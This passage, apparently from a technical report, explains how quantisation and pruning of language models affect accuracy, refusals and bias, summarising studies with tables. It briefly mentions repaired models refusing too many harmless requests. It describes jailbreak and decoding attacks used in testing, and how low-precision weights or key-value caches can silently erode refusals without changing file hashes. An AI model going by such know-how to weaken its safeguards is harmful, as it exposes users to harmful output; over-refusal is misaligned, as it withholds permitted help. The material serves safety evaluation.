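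Lin and colleagues tested real mismatches between calibration and test text, using medical abstracts and company emails, again at 3 bits. Calibrating on the abstracts instead of the emails raised perplexity on emails from 45.5 to 50.4 with GPTQ, and from 44.6 to 45.1 with AWQ. In another test, on short Python programs, a 4-bit code model scored 32.0 per cent with GPTQ and 37.5 per cent with plain rounding, compared with 38.5 per cent at 16 bits. These comparisons come from AWQ's developers, but the results fit the way GPTQ works.

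A sample of web pages or news contains few requests for help with a weapon and hardly any refusals, so it gives the rounding method little information about which weights matter for handling such requests. Quantisation may still preserve refusals, because they may depend on channels that ordinary text also uses. Frantar and colleagues measured only accuracy and perplexity, and called for a study of how compression affects bias.

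The calibration objective can also include safety. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) added harmful prompts to the calibration set and a term to the objective that pushes their activations away from those of harmless prompts. They applied this to Llama 2 chat models that refused less often after fine-tuning. On average, the share of harmful answers fell from 37.3 to 7.6 per cent, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

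### Floating 4-bit formats

The integer grid has evenly spaced values, but most weights lie near zero. Floating-point formats place more of their values there. As *INT4 vs FP4* explains, FP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The gaps between these values widen from 0.5 near zero to 2 between 4 and 6.

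FP4 also needs a scale for each group. In MXFP4, an open standard, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 weights share an 8-bit scale that can also take values between powers of two, for a total of about 4.5 bits per weight. NF4, a format common in fine-tuning, has no exponent bits. Its 16 values are spaced so that weights following a normal distribution use each value about equally often. Software looks up each weight's value and computes in 16 bits.

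| Original weight | 4-bit integer | NF4 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| −0.04 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In this group, all three floating formats keep the weight that the integer grid lost. MXFP4 misses the largest weight because its scale has to be 0.125, the power of two that fits. (The NVFP4 column ignores the small error from rounding the scale.)

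The choice of format often depends on the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips compute directly in FP4, but US export restrictions keep them out of China. *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the hosting company Baseten, gives this as the reason Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking with 4-bit integers. Baseten converted the weights to NVFP4 to serve the model faster on Blackwell. The conversion can change weights even though both formats use 4 bits. For example, FP4 cannot represent 5 at the same scale, so a stored 5 has to become 4 or 6.

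### Quantisation-aware training and models released in 4 bits

In quantisation-aware training, the computer keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. It uses rounded values to make each prediction, measures the error, and adjusts the high-precision copy. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its slope gives no information about how to adjust the weights. The usual remedy is to ignore the rounding when calculating the adjustment. In the example, a weight of 0.23 acts as 0.20 until training pushes the stored copy past 0.25, when it starts to act as 0.30. Meanwhile, the other weights adapt to the rounded value.

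Moonshot AI used this procedure in post-training for Kimi K2 Thinking and rounded only the experts' weights to 4-bit integers. A trillion weights at 4 bits would fill 500 GB, and the scales and higher-precision parts bring the file to 594 GB. The file is more than half the size of the previous model's because that model was already 8-bit (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Moonshot AI calls the resulting speed-up "lossless" on the model's download page. The company's announcement gives only 4-bit benchmark scores, and without scores from a 16-bit version trained in the same way, readers can't tell how much the rounding reduced performance.

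OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, two open-weight models from August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI post-trained both with the expert weights in MXFP4. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights. Storing the 114.7 billion weights in its expert layers at 4.25 bits each and the rest at 16 bits takes 60.7 GiB, close to the 60.8 GiB listed in the model card. At 16 bits throughout, the file would take about 218 GiB and would not fit on a single 80 GB chip.

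In the quantisation section of the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI does not state which precision it used for the benchmark scores. The scores are probably for the MXFP4 version, since OpenAI post-trained the models in that format. Expanding gpt-oss to 16 bits, fine-tuning it and rounding it again produces a modified model, even if the new file is also in MXFP4.

Developers are now trying to use 4-bit formats for more of training. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) compares gpt-oss-20b trained in MXFP4 with a 16-bit run of the same length. The MXFP4 run had a validation loss of 3.342, against 3.328 for the 16-bit run, so its perplexity was about 1.4 per cent higher. During such training, some weights near the midpoint between two grid values jump back and forth. Damping these jumps halved the gap. Several other changes made the individual multiplications more accurate without improving the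 trained model.

### How much ability survives

Quantising a model to 8 bits, or to 4 with a good method, lowers its scores on standard tests only slightly. In 2024 Red Hat, a software company that publishes quantised models, ran more than half a million evaluations of its own quantised versions of Llama 3.1. The models had 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and the formats were two kinds of W8A8 and W4A16. On one set of tests, every version kept over 99 per cent of the original's average score, but Red Hat had tuned its quantisation on those tests. On a harder set not used for tuning, the versions kept close to 99 per cent on average, and none kept less than 96 per cent. On programming tests, the 8-bit models kept 99.9 per cent and the 4-bit models 98.9 per cent.

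The choice of quantisation method matters much more below 4 bits. The perplexities in this table come from Frantar and colleagues for OPT and from Lin and colleagues for Llama 2.

| Model and method | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, plain rounding, one scale per row | 8.34 | 10.54 | about 7,300 |
| OPT-175B, GPTQ, one scale per row | 8.34 | 8.37 | 8.68 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain rounding, groups of 128 | 5.47 | 5.73 | 6.66 |
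| Llama 2 7B, AWQ, groups of 128 | 5.47 | 5.60 | 6.24 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain rounding, groups of 128 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.98 |
| Llama 2 70B, AWQ, groups of 128 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 3.74 |

At a perplexity of 7,300, the model no longer produces usable text. Larger models lose much less accuracy at 2 bits. When Lin and colleagues combined AWQ with GPTQ in groups of 64 weights, perplexity still rose from 14.6 to 35.7 for an OPT model with 1.3 billion weights, but only from 9.6 to 11.4 for one with 30 billion.

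Quantisation can make a model worse at reasoning while barely changing its perplexity. With plain 4-bit rounding, the perplexity of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 rose only from 4.88 to 4.98, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps, fell from 26.2 to 21.2 per cent. With AWQ, the score fell only to 25.3 per cent. Llama 2 is old and weak by current standards, so the size of the loss may be different in newer models.

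Rounding should cause more trouble in long outputs, because they contain more tokens that it could change. If it changes the model's choice of token at 1 position in 200, and the changes are independent, a 10-token answer has about a 5 per cent chance of containing a change, while a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would contain about 50. Most would be harmless changes of wording, and a reasoning model can correct some of its mistakes, but each change could still introduce an error. This fits Moonshot AI's reason for choosing quantisation-aware training.

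Long inputs raise a separate problem when the key-value cache is also stored in low precision, because every later token is computed using the rounded entries. The cached keys also have outliers, so Ashkboos and colleagues had to rotate them before storing them in 4 bits.

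## What does quantisation change in a model's behaviour?

A good 4-bit method reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, but its effect on refusals and bias is harder to predict. In one experiment, the same 4-bit rounding made one model more likely to continue a harmful reply, made another comply less often, and had no clear effect on a third. In most studies, 8-bit versions stayed closer to the original models.

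Most of the evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and only one study included a model as large as 72 billion. None of the studies reports results for a frontier model.

### Refusals and harmful replies

To test refusals, researchers send a model harmful requests and usually have a second model, the judge, label the replies. They then report the refusal rate or the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get a harmful reply.

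Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantised versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, with each model's highest-precision version. Of these, 34 were in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Kadadekar looked for versions that would pass a quality check despite refusing much less, meaning that a quality score fell by no more than 2 points and refusals by at least 10. Nine versions met both conditions, including seven made with AWQ or GPTQ:

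| Model | Method | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text. Rounding is unlikely to have improved a 1-billion-weight model by 8 points, so part of the result may come from a weakness in the score. The losses also depend on how one counts refusals. On the judge's labels, the largest change under GPTQ was 51.4 points rather than 68.2, still a collapse. At Q4_K_M, a GGUF level that uses about 5 bits per weight, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points on those labels.

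Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They ran nine models from six families at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), using six temperatures, and had six judge models label about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest increase, from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent, was in SmolLM3-3B, which had been the weakest model before quantisation. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) audited 66 quantised versions and found no method that was consistently the safest, according to Kaya (2026) in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

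*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B Instruct. One test was a decoding attack, in which the tester changes the sampling settings to draw out harmful replies. With the same settings, the attack succeeded 25.1 per cent of the time on the original Llama and 42.4 per cent after 4-bit AWQ. The paper also gives a rate of 0.3 per cent for the original Llama, but that figure comes from a different test and should not be compared with the 42.4 per cent. Across six settings, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama's rate by between 4.5 and 17.3 points and Gemma's by between 5.7 and 7.5. Even 8-bit AWQ raised Llama's rate by between 3.4 and 15.9 points, a larger effect than other studies found at 8 bits.

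The other three methods in that paper (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA) include fine-tuning, so their results combine its effects with those of quantisation. With harmless conversations as training data, the attack success rate on Llama was 16.9 to 42.3 per cent at 4 bits and 15.1 to 41.7 per cent at 8 bits. Halving the number of bits hardly changed the rate, which suggests that fine-tuning caused most of the loss of safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) supports this reading. Researchers fine-tuned models on text the models had generated themselves, which involves the same process, including quantisation, but no new content. Safety fell only slightly, and much less than with new data.

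Providers can also change how often a model refuses by storing its key-value cache in fewer bits. This leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing the hashes of two weight files would not reveal it. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied by four bits between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

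### The same rounding, opposite effects

Kaya's own experiment tested three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, in two ways. In the forced start, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the free start, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get round refusals.

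After plain 4-bit rounding, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2 per cent of the forced starts, up from 18.0 per cent at 16 bits. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change on the forced-start test, but on the free-start test it complied with 34.8 per cent of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 per cent. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

Llama did not become better at recognising harm. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, though Kaya had not planned that comparison. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests hardly changed.

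Kaya then made further versions of the two models that had shifted:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: change in harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start: change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

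AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, while MXFP4 reproduced Llama's but not Qwen's. Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly. A label such as "4-bit" is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular file will refuse as the original model did, even when the model's name is the same.

### Bias

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) quantised ten models in five ways each and tested them on 13 bias datasets. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Nine datasets had fixed answer choices, and the other four required free-text answers, which the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled safe or unsafe.

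Quantisation significantly changed 11.4 per cent of the average bias scores, after a correction for running many tests. Increases and decreases were about equally common. Even where the averages did not change significantly, 13 to 14 per cent of individual answers flipped between biased and unbiased on two of the fixed-answer datasets, and 21 per cent did on FMT10K, a test of multi-turn conversations.

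The 21 per cent figure depends on Llama Guard, a classifier that makes many mistakes. Hua and colleagues had a graduate student check pairs of replies from three of the other free-text tests. The student confirmed 64 per cent of the changes that Llama Guard had detected, and agreed in 88 per cent of the cases where it had detected no change. The fixed-answer results do not have this problem, because the researchers read the chosen option directly from the model's probabilities.

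Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2 per cent of the average scores, compared with 9 to 13 per cent for the four 4-bit methods. Stronger compression therefore made bias less predictable without raising it overall. These results do not support the claim that more compression generally means more bias, which remains uncertain. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

An average over all social groups can also hide opposite changes for individual groups. On BBQ, a test whose questions give too little information to answer, biased answers about men rose by 1.6 points across all the quantised models, but by 18.6 points in the smallest Qwen model with plain 4-bit rounding. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model quantised with GPTQ. Hua and colleagues chose these extreme cases from many groups and models, and the test has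 only 64 questions about short people, so they do not indicate how large a typical shift is. They show that someone who needs fair treatment of one group has to test the model on that group.

Quantisation can also change which model ranks best. On FMT10K, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights moved from fifth place to first after plain 4-bit rounding, while a Llama model with 1 billion fell from second to fourth. A buyer who compared the 16-bit models and then deployed a 4-bit version could have missed the model that ranked higher at 4 bits.

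The measured effect of quantisation on bias depends heavily on the test. Average scores on BBQ and three other fixed-answer datasets hardly moved, whereas up to 41 per cent of the averages changed significantly on a dataset in which models play members of different social groups. The free-text tests showed the largest changes, in both directions. A developer who ran only a few short multiple-choice tests could therefore miss changes in bias that appear in longer answers. This may explain some of the disagreement among the earlier studies counted by Hua and colleagues, which variously found less bias, more bias and no effect.

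### Why the studies disagree

Studies of how quantisation affects refusals conflict partly because they measure different things. Kadadekar tested 4-bit AWQ, as did Prasad and Pal, but Kadadekar's main results concern refusal rates, while Prasad and Pal's concern attack success. If a damaged model writes nonsense instead of refusing, its refusal rate falls, but the attacker gets nothing useful. The two studies also used different sets of models, and nobody has run one study's model files through the other's tests, so it is unclear how much of the conflict the difference in measures explains.

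The size of the measured shift also depends on how replies are labelled. In Kaya's forced start, Qwen's shift was 6.2 points using the judge model's labels and 19.4 using human labels, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the human figure. Most replies reached the 128-token limit. The human labels counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to provide what was requested, whereas the judge tended to look for the harmful content itself. Both sets of labels showed a shift, but Kaya was the only human annotator. In Kadadekar's data, counting refusals by keyword and using the judge gave rates that differed by 65 points for one version of Mistral 7B.

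Some changes would happen without quantisation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts with different random seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1 per cent at a temperature of zero to 23.6 per cent at a temperature of 1. Prasad and Pal also consider temperature a larger risk than quantisation. In vulnerable models, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0 per cent at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantisation and a high temperature was mostly no worse than the sum of their separate effects.

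Kaya used the 8-bit versions as a control for this kind of noise. At 8 bits, the judge's label changed on 3 to 10 per cent of forced-start prompts, but the changes went both ways and the overall rate did not shift significantly. Counting changed labels would therefore have exaggerated the effect of 4-bit quantisation.

### Which explanations hold up?

The evidence is against explaining the changes in refusals as part of a general decline in performance. Of Kaya's three models, Llama lost the least predictive accuracy at 4 bits, yet it had the largest shift in the free start. Qwen lost more accuracy with MXFP4 than with plain rounding, but its forced-start behaviour did not change. Kadadekar compared 36 pairings of quality and safety measures, and in every one, better quality went with better safety in some models and with worse safety in others.

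A model's uncertainty about an answer helps predict whether quantisation will change it. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty with normalised entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when every option is equally likely. On BBQ, 21 per cent of the most uncertain answers changed after quantisation, compared with 6 per cent of the most confident ones. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped continuations, the figures were 11 and 1 per cent.

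The researchers also tested whether uncertainty causes the flips. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to be more or less certain on some of the BBQ questions, then quantised it and tested it on held-out questions. Raising its uncertainty led to more flips. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's uncertainty, and they tried this on only one very small model.

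But uncertainty does not explain why a model's overall refusal rate moves in one direction. If close decisions changed in either direction at random, the changes would roughly cancel, as they did in Kaya's 8-bit versions. In a follow-up that left out the GGUF versions, Kadadekar found that changes in the entropy of the first token did not distinguish the versions with hidden refusal losses from the others.

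Another possible cause is the calibration data, which usually contain few refusals. They could contribute, but they cannot be the whole cause, because plain rounding uses no calibration data and still produced both of Kaya's shifts. AWQ, which does use calibration data, removed Llama's shift and kept most of Qwen's. In the bias tests, AWQ changed 11 per cent of average scores and plain 4-bit rounding changed 12 per cent.

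A related idea is that safety depends on a few weights that rounding can easily damage. Kadadekar found that the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but the ratio was similar in versions that kept their refusals. In many chat models, refusing corresponds to a direction in the activations. This direction stayed almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.97) in all 11 of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions, including those that had largely stopped refusing. Kaya measured how far the activations moved along this direction and found similar movements in versions whose behaviour had not changed.

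Kaya's main experiment tested whether the exact pattern of rounding errors matters, or only their size. If *W* is the original weights and *E* is the error that rounding adds, the quantised model is *W* + *E*. Kaya built 16-bit models of the form *W* + *aE*, with *a* set to −1, ½, 1 and 2. Kaya also built six models with errors of the same overall size in a random pattern, three by shuffling the real errors among neighbouring weights and three by using random noise.

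The random patterns changed compliance little on average, by +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, compared with +6.2 and −10.3 for real rounding. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated shifts, to −3.0 and +3.7 points, although neither reversal was statistically significant by itself. Doubling the error made both shifts larger. Applying half the error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often but raised its perplexity by only about 0.5 per cent.

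The direction of these two shifts therefore depended largely on which weights the rounding raised and which it lowered. Two 4-bit files of the same model contain different rounding errors, which would explain why audits of different files disagree. The experiment covers only two small models and six random patterns. In Llama, the three shuffled versions produced almost half the real shift, so some of that model's change may be a general effect of disturbing its weights.

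None of these explanations yet lets an engineer predict which file will refuse less, so each file needs testing. Kadadekar proposes a first screen that takes less work than full testing, based on how varied the wording of a model's refusals has become. It flagged 22 of the 45 quantised versions for full testing, including all nine with hidden losses and another that had narrowly missed the quality condition. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same 45 versions, so how well it would work on others is unknown.

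### Repairs and their costs

Quantising to 8 bits is the simplest precaution. Kaya recommends it where memory allows, as do Hua and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' results for 8-bit AWQ are a reason to test even 8-bit versions.

Engineers can also keep the weights that matter most for safety at full precision. Chen and colleagues scored each weight by how strongly it affected the model's replies to a set of prompts, left the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. The decoding attack that had succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time against Llama with AWQ succeeded 25.0 per cent of the time against this version, about the same as against the original model. Scores for general usefulness stayed level with those of the AWQ version. By default, Chen and colleagues treat 60 per cent of the weights as critical. Keeping that many at 16 bits would raise the average to 11.2 bits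 per weight and lose most of the saving from 4-bit storage.

Their main method, Q-resafe, avoids this by retraining the quantised model and rounding the changes:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the quantised model.
2. Mark the original's reply as the better one in each pair.
3. Train the quantised model to prefer the better replies, changing only the weights that score highest for safety.
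4. Round the changes to the quantised format, and recalculate from time to time which weights count as critical.

The table shows results for 4-bit versions of Llama made with QLoRA, which had an attack success rate of 42.3 per cent before any repair. Q-resafe builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse replies.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Computing time (GPU hours) |
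|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9% | 3.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 2.4% | 1.2 |

Ordinary DPO repaired the model equally well, so Q-resafe's advantage is speed. The experiment also counts against the idea that safety depends on very few weights. Updating the top 20 per cent of weights left an attack success rate of 13.9 per cent, and updating 40 per cent left 5.5 per cent. The rate came close to its lowest value only when 60 per cent were updated. Q-resafe was less effective when the training data contained harmful examples, and Llama's attack success rate still ended up 13.6 percentage points above the original model's.

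A third option is to account for safety during rounding, as Tan and colleagues did, though their model lost 0.7 points of accuracy. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) also adds an alignment term to the quantisation objective. Such methods avoid a separate round of training afterwards, but the engineer has to choose harmful prompts that represent what users will ask.

A repair can also make a model refuse too often. Chen and colleagues checked usefulness with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which score the quality of answers to ordinary requests. Neither is designed to count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a repaired model could refuse too many of them and still appear as useful as before.

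## How does pruning work, and what does it change?

Unlike quantisation, pruning removes some weights, usually by setting them to zero. Pruning has weakened refusals in some experiments and strengthened them in others, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose which weights to remove.

### Which kinds of pruning save time?

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, wherever they are in the model. Ordinary chips still multiply by these zeros, and ordinary files still store them. When Rath and Maliakkal pruned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on an Apple computer, the model was 14.50 GB and took about 0.27 seconds per question, however many weights they removed. A special format could store only the remaining weights and a one-bit marker for each position, but common file formats don't do this.

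In 2:4 pruning, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip these zeros because the pattern is regular. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times for the matrix multiplications in a 65-billion-weight Llama. A complete 7-billion-weight model ran only 1.24 times as fast, since a model also does work that the pattern doesn't speed up. The pattern also reduces accuracy. A 13-billion-weight Llama pruned this way averaged 52.3 per cent on seven tests, below the 60.0 per cent average of an unpruned 7-billion-weight Llama.

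Structured pruning removes whole parts of a model, such as layers, experts or attention heads (the units within a layer that draw information from earlier tokens). Removing layers or heads leaves fewer or smaller matrices, so the model runs faster on any chip without special software. Removing experts mainly saves memory.

### Choosing the weights

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, questioned the assumption that small weights matter least. They scored each weight *w*ⱼ by how much its removal should raise the training error:

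*s*ⱼ = ½ *H*ⱼⱼ *w*ⱼ²

*H* is the Hessian of the training error, and *H*ⱼⱼ measures how sharply the error curves as that weight alone changes. A small weight can therefore rank above a larger one if the error is very sensitive to the smaller one.

This score treats each weight separately. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which also accounts for how weights interact. It scores a weight by *w*ⱼ² / [*H*⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, up to a constant factor, and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the one removed. For a whole language model, *H* would have billions of rows, far too many to invert.

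*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made the idea practical by working on one layer at a time and trying to preserve that layer's output on calibration text. It goes through the columns in a fixed order, as GPTQ does. Suppose a layer has two inputs, each with an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.8. Removing a weight of 0.06 from the second input gives an average squared error of 0.0036. Adding 0.048 (0.8 × 0.06) to the first input's weight to compensate reduces the error to 0.0013.

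Removing half of OPT-175B's weights with SparseGPT slightly improved its perplexity, from 8.35 to 8.21. Removing half with magnitude pruning raised its perplexity to about 43,000. Frantar and Alistarh also combined pruning with quantisation by keeping half the weights at 4 bits each and using one bit per original weight to mark whether it was kept, which averages 3 bits per original weight. This gave OPT-175B a perplexity of 8.29, compared with 8.68 when GPTQ rounded all its weights to 3 bits.

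Sun and colleagues dropped the adjustment step and used a much simpler score, called Wanda:

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight connecting input *j* to output *i*, and ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input *j*'s squared values over the calibration text. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's if you ignore a small stabilising term and the correlations between inputs, so Wanda applies the simplification from *Optimal Brain Damage* to each layer's output.

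The two methods can remove different weights, as the four weights from the rounding example show. Suppose all four feed the same output, the fourth receives an outlier input, and an engineer wants to remove two of them. The table uses each input's typical size instead of its norm, which gives the same ranking.

| Weight | Typical input size | Wanda score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
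| 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | keep | keep |
| 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 | keep | remove |
| −0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | remove | remove |
| 0.06 | 20 | 1.20 | remove | keep |

If the inputs are uncorrelated, magnitude pruning gives an average squared error of 0.04² + (0.06 × 20)², or about 1.44. Wanda gives 0.04² + 0.23², or about 0.05.

On real models, Wanda performs about as well as SparseGPT. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from Llama models and measured perplexity:

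| Model and pattern | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unstructured | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| 7B, 2:4 | 5.68 | 42.13 | 11.00 | 11.53 |
| 65B, unstructured | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| 65B, 2:4 | 3.56 | 7.11 | 6.28 | 6.25 |

Computing the scores for the 7-billion-weight model took Wanda about half a second and SparseGPT more than three minutes. Later methods such as *Wanda++* (2025) add gradient information to the score.

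Like GPTQ, both methods rely on calibration text from web pages. Suppose the fourth input in the example had a typical size of 1 on web pages but 20 on harmful requests. Its weight would score only 0.06 during calibration, and Wanda would remove it. Removing it would barely affect perplexity on web text but could make the model's responses to harmful requests much worse.

### Removing whole parts and retraining

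Structured pruning damages a model more because removing an attention head or layer removes its important weights along with the unimportant ones. Frantar and Alistarh write that engineers can easily remove 90 per cent of the individual weights in ResNet50, a common image network, but struggle to remove more than half in whole columns without losing accuracy, even with extensive retraining.

Retraining lets the remaining parts of a pruned model take over some of the work the removed parts did. Sun and colleagues measured this for 2:4 pruning, which lowered a 7-billion-weight Llama model's score on the seven tests from 60.0 to 48.5 per cent. Three days of retraining on four chips raised it to 56.2 per cent.

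NVIDIA's Minitron models combine structured pruning with retraining by distillation. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues started from a model with 15 billion weights. They scored its parts by the size of their activations on a small sample of text, removed the lowest-scoring ones, and trained the smaller model to match the original's predictions. They made models of 8 and 4 billion weights this way, using as little as one fortieth of the training tokens needed to train each from scratch. Mistral AI used a similar method for the Ministral models, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the combination to a Polish model.

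In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can remove whole experts. Removing half of the experts in the larger gpt-oss model would eliminate about 57 billion of its 117 billion weights. This mostly saves memory, because the model still runs the same number of experts for each token.

*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Cerebras, scores an expert by the average size of its output, weighted by how strongly the model relies on it. The average covers only the tokens sent to that expert, so a rarely used expert with a large effect can still score high enough to be kept. The researchers removed half the experts from Kimi K2 and a large Qwen coding model, and reported almost no loss in writing code and using tools. These tests don't cover refusals, and an expert that mainly handles refusals might score low on a calibration sample of code.

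### What pruned models lose

The concern that average scores hide the damage from pruning began with image networks. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues trained many networks at each level of pruning and looked for images where the label the networks gave most often changed. Overall accuracy stayed similar, but the pruned networks did much worse on a small share of the images, often unusual ones. In a 2020 follow-up, the researchers found that compression reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups of people.

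Rath and Maliakkal looked for similar hidden damage in three chat models with 3.8 to 9 billion weights. They removed 10 to 70 per cent of the weights, choosing them at random, by magnitude or with Wanda, then asked each version 12,148 BBQ questions five times. The correct answer to every question was "unknown", and a model guessing at random would choose the stereotyped option a third of the time.

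Removing half of Mistral's weights with Wanda raised its share of stereotyped answers from 28 to 52 per cent, well above the guessing rate. Removing half at random raised its perplexity to about 98,000 and left stereotyped answers at the guessing rate. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that better pruning methods are more dangerous, because the pruned model still writes fluently and its loss of safety is harder to notice.

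The results for the other two models don't support such a general conclusion. Removing half the weights with Wanda left Gemma 2's rate unchanged. In Phi-3.5, magnitude pruning did more harm, raising the rate from 15 per cent to about the level expected from guessing, while it was 14 per cent with Wanda.

The study reports that, at 70 per cent removal, Wanda introduced stereotyped answers on 48 to 59 per cent of the questions on which the original models had given none. But a question counted if even one of five attempts produced a stereotyped answer. A model that guessed afresh each time would do this on 87 per cent of questions, and one that repeated its first guess would do it on 33 per cent. The overall rates of stereotyped answers were 33, 38 and 41 per cent, at or not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Much of the change may therefore have occurred because the models became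 less able to recognise unanswerable questions, not because they developed a new preference for stereotypes. That is still a serious fault, but perplexity rose by 63 to 657 per cent in these versions, so an ordinary quality check should have caught it.

The study also calls pruning a categorically greater risk than quantisation, comparing the 48 to 59 per cent with the 21 per cent of flipped answers that Hua and colleagues found. The figures come from different models and tests, and the higher one comes from very heavy pruning.

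Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, sending the same 100 harmful prompts to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and after magnitude pruning of 10 and 20 per cent of the weights. The paper reports, as percentages, how many prompts flipped between refusal and compliance and how many refusals disappeared. Subtracting the lost refusals from the flips gives the number of new refusals, assuming both percentages are of all 100 prompts, which seems likely because they are whole numbers.

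| Model | 4 bits: refusals lost / gained | 10% pruned: lost / gained | 20% pruned: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
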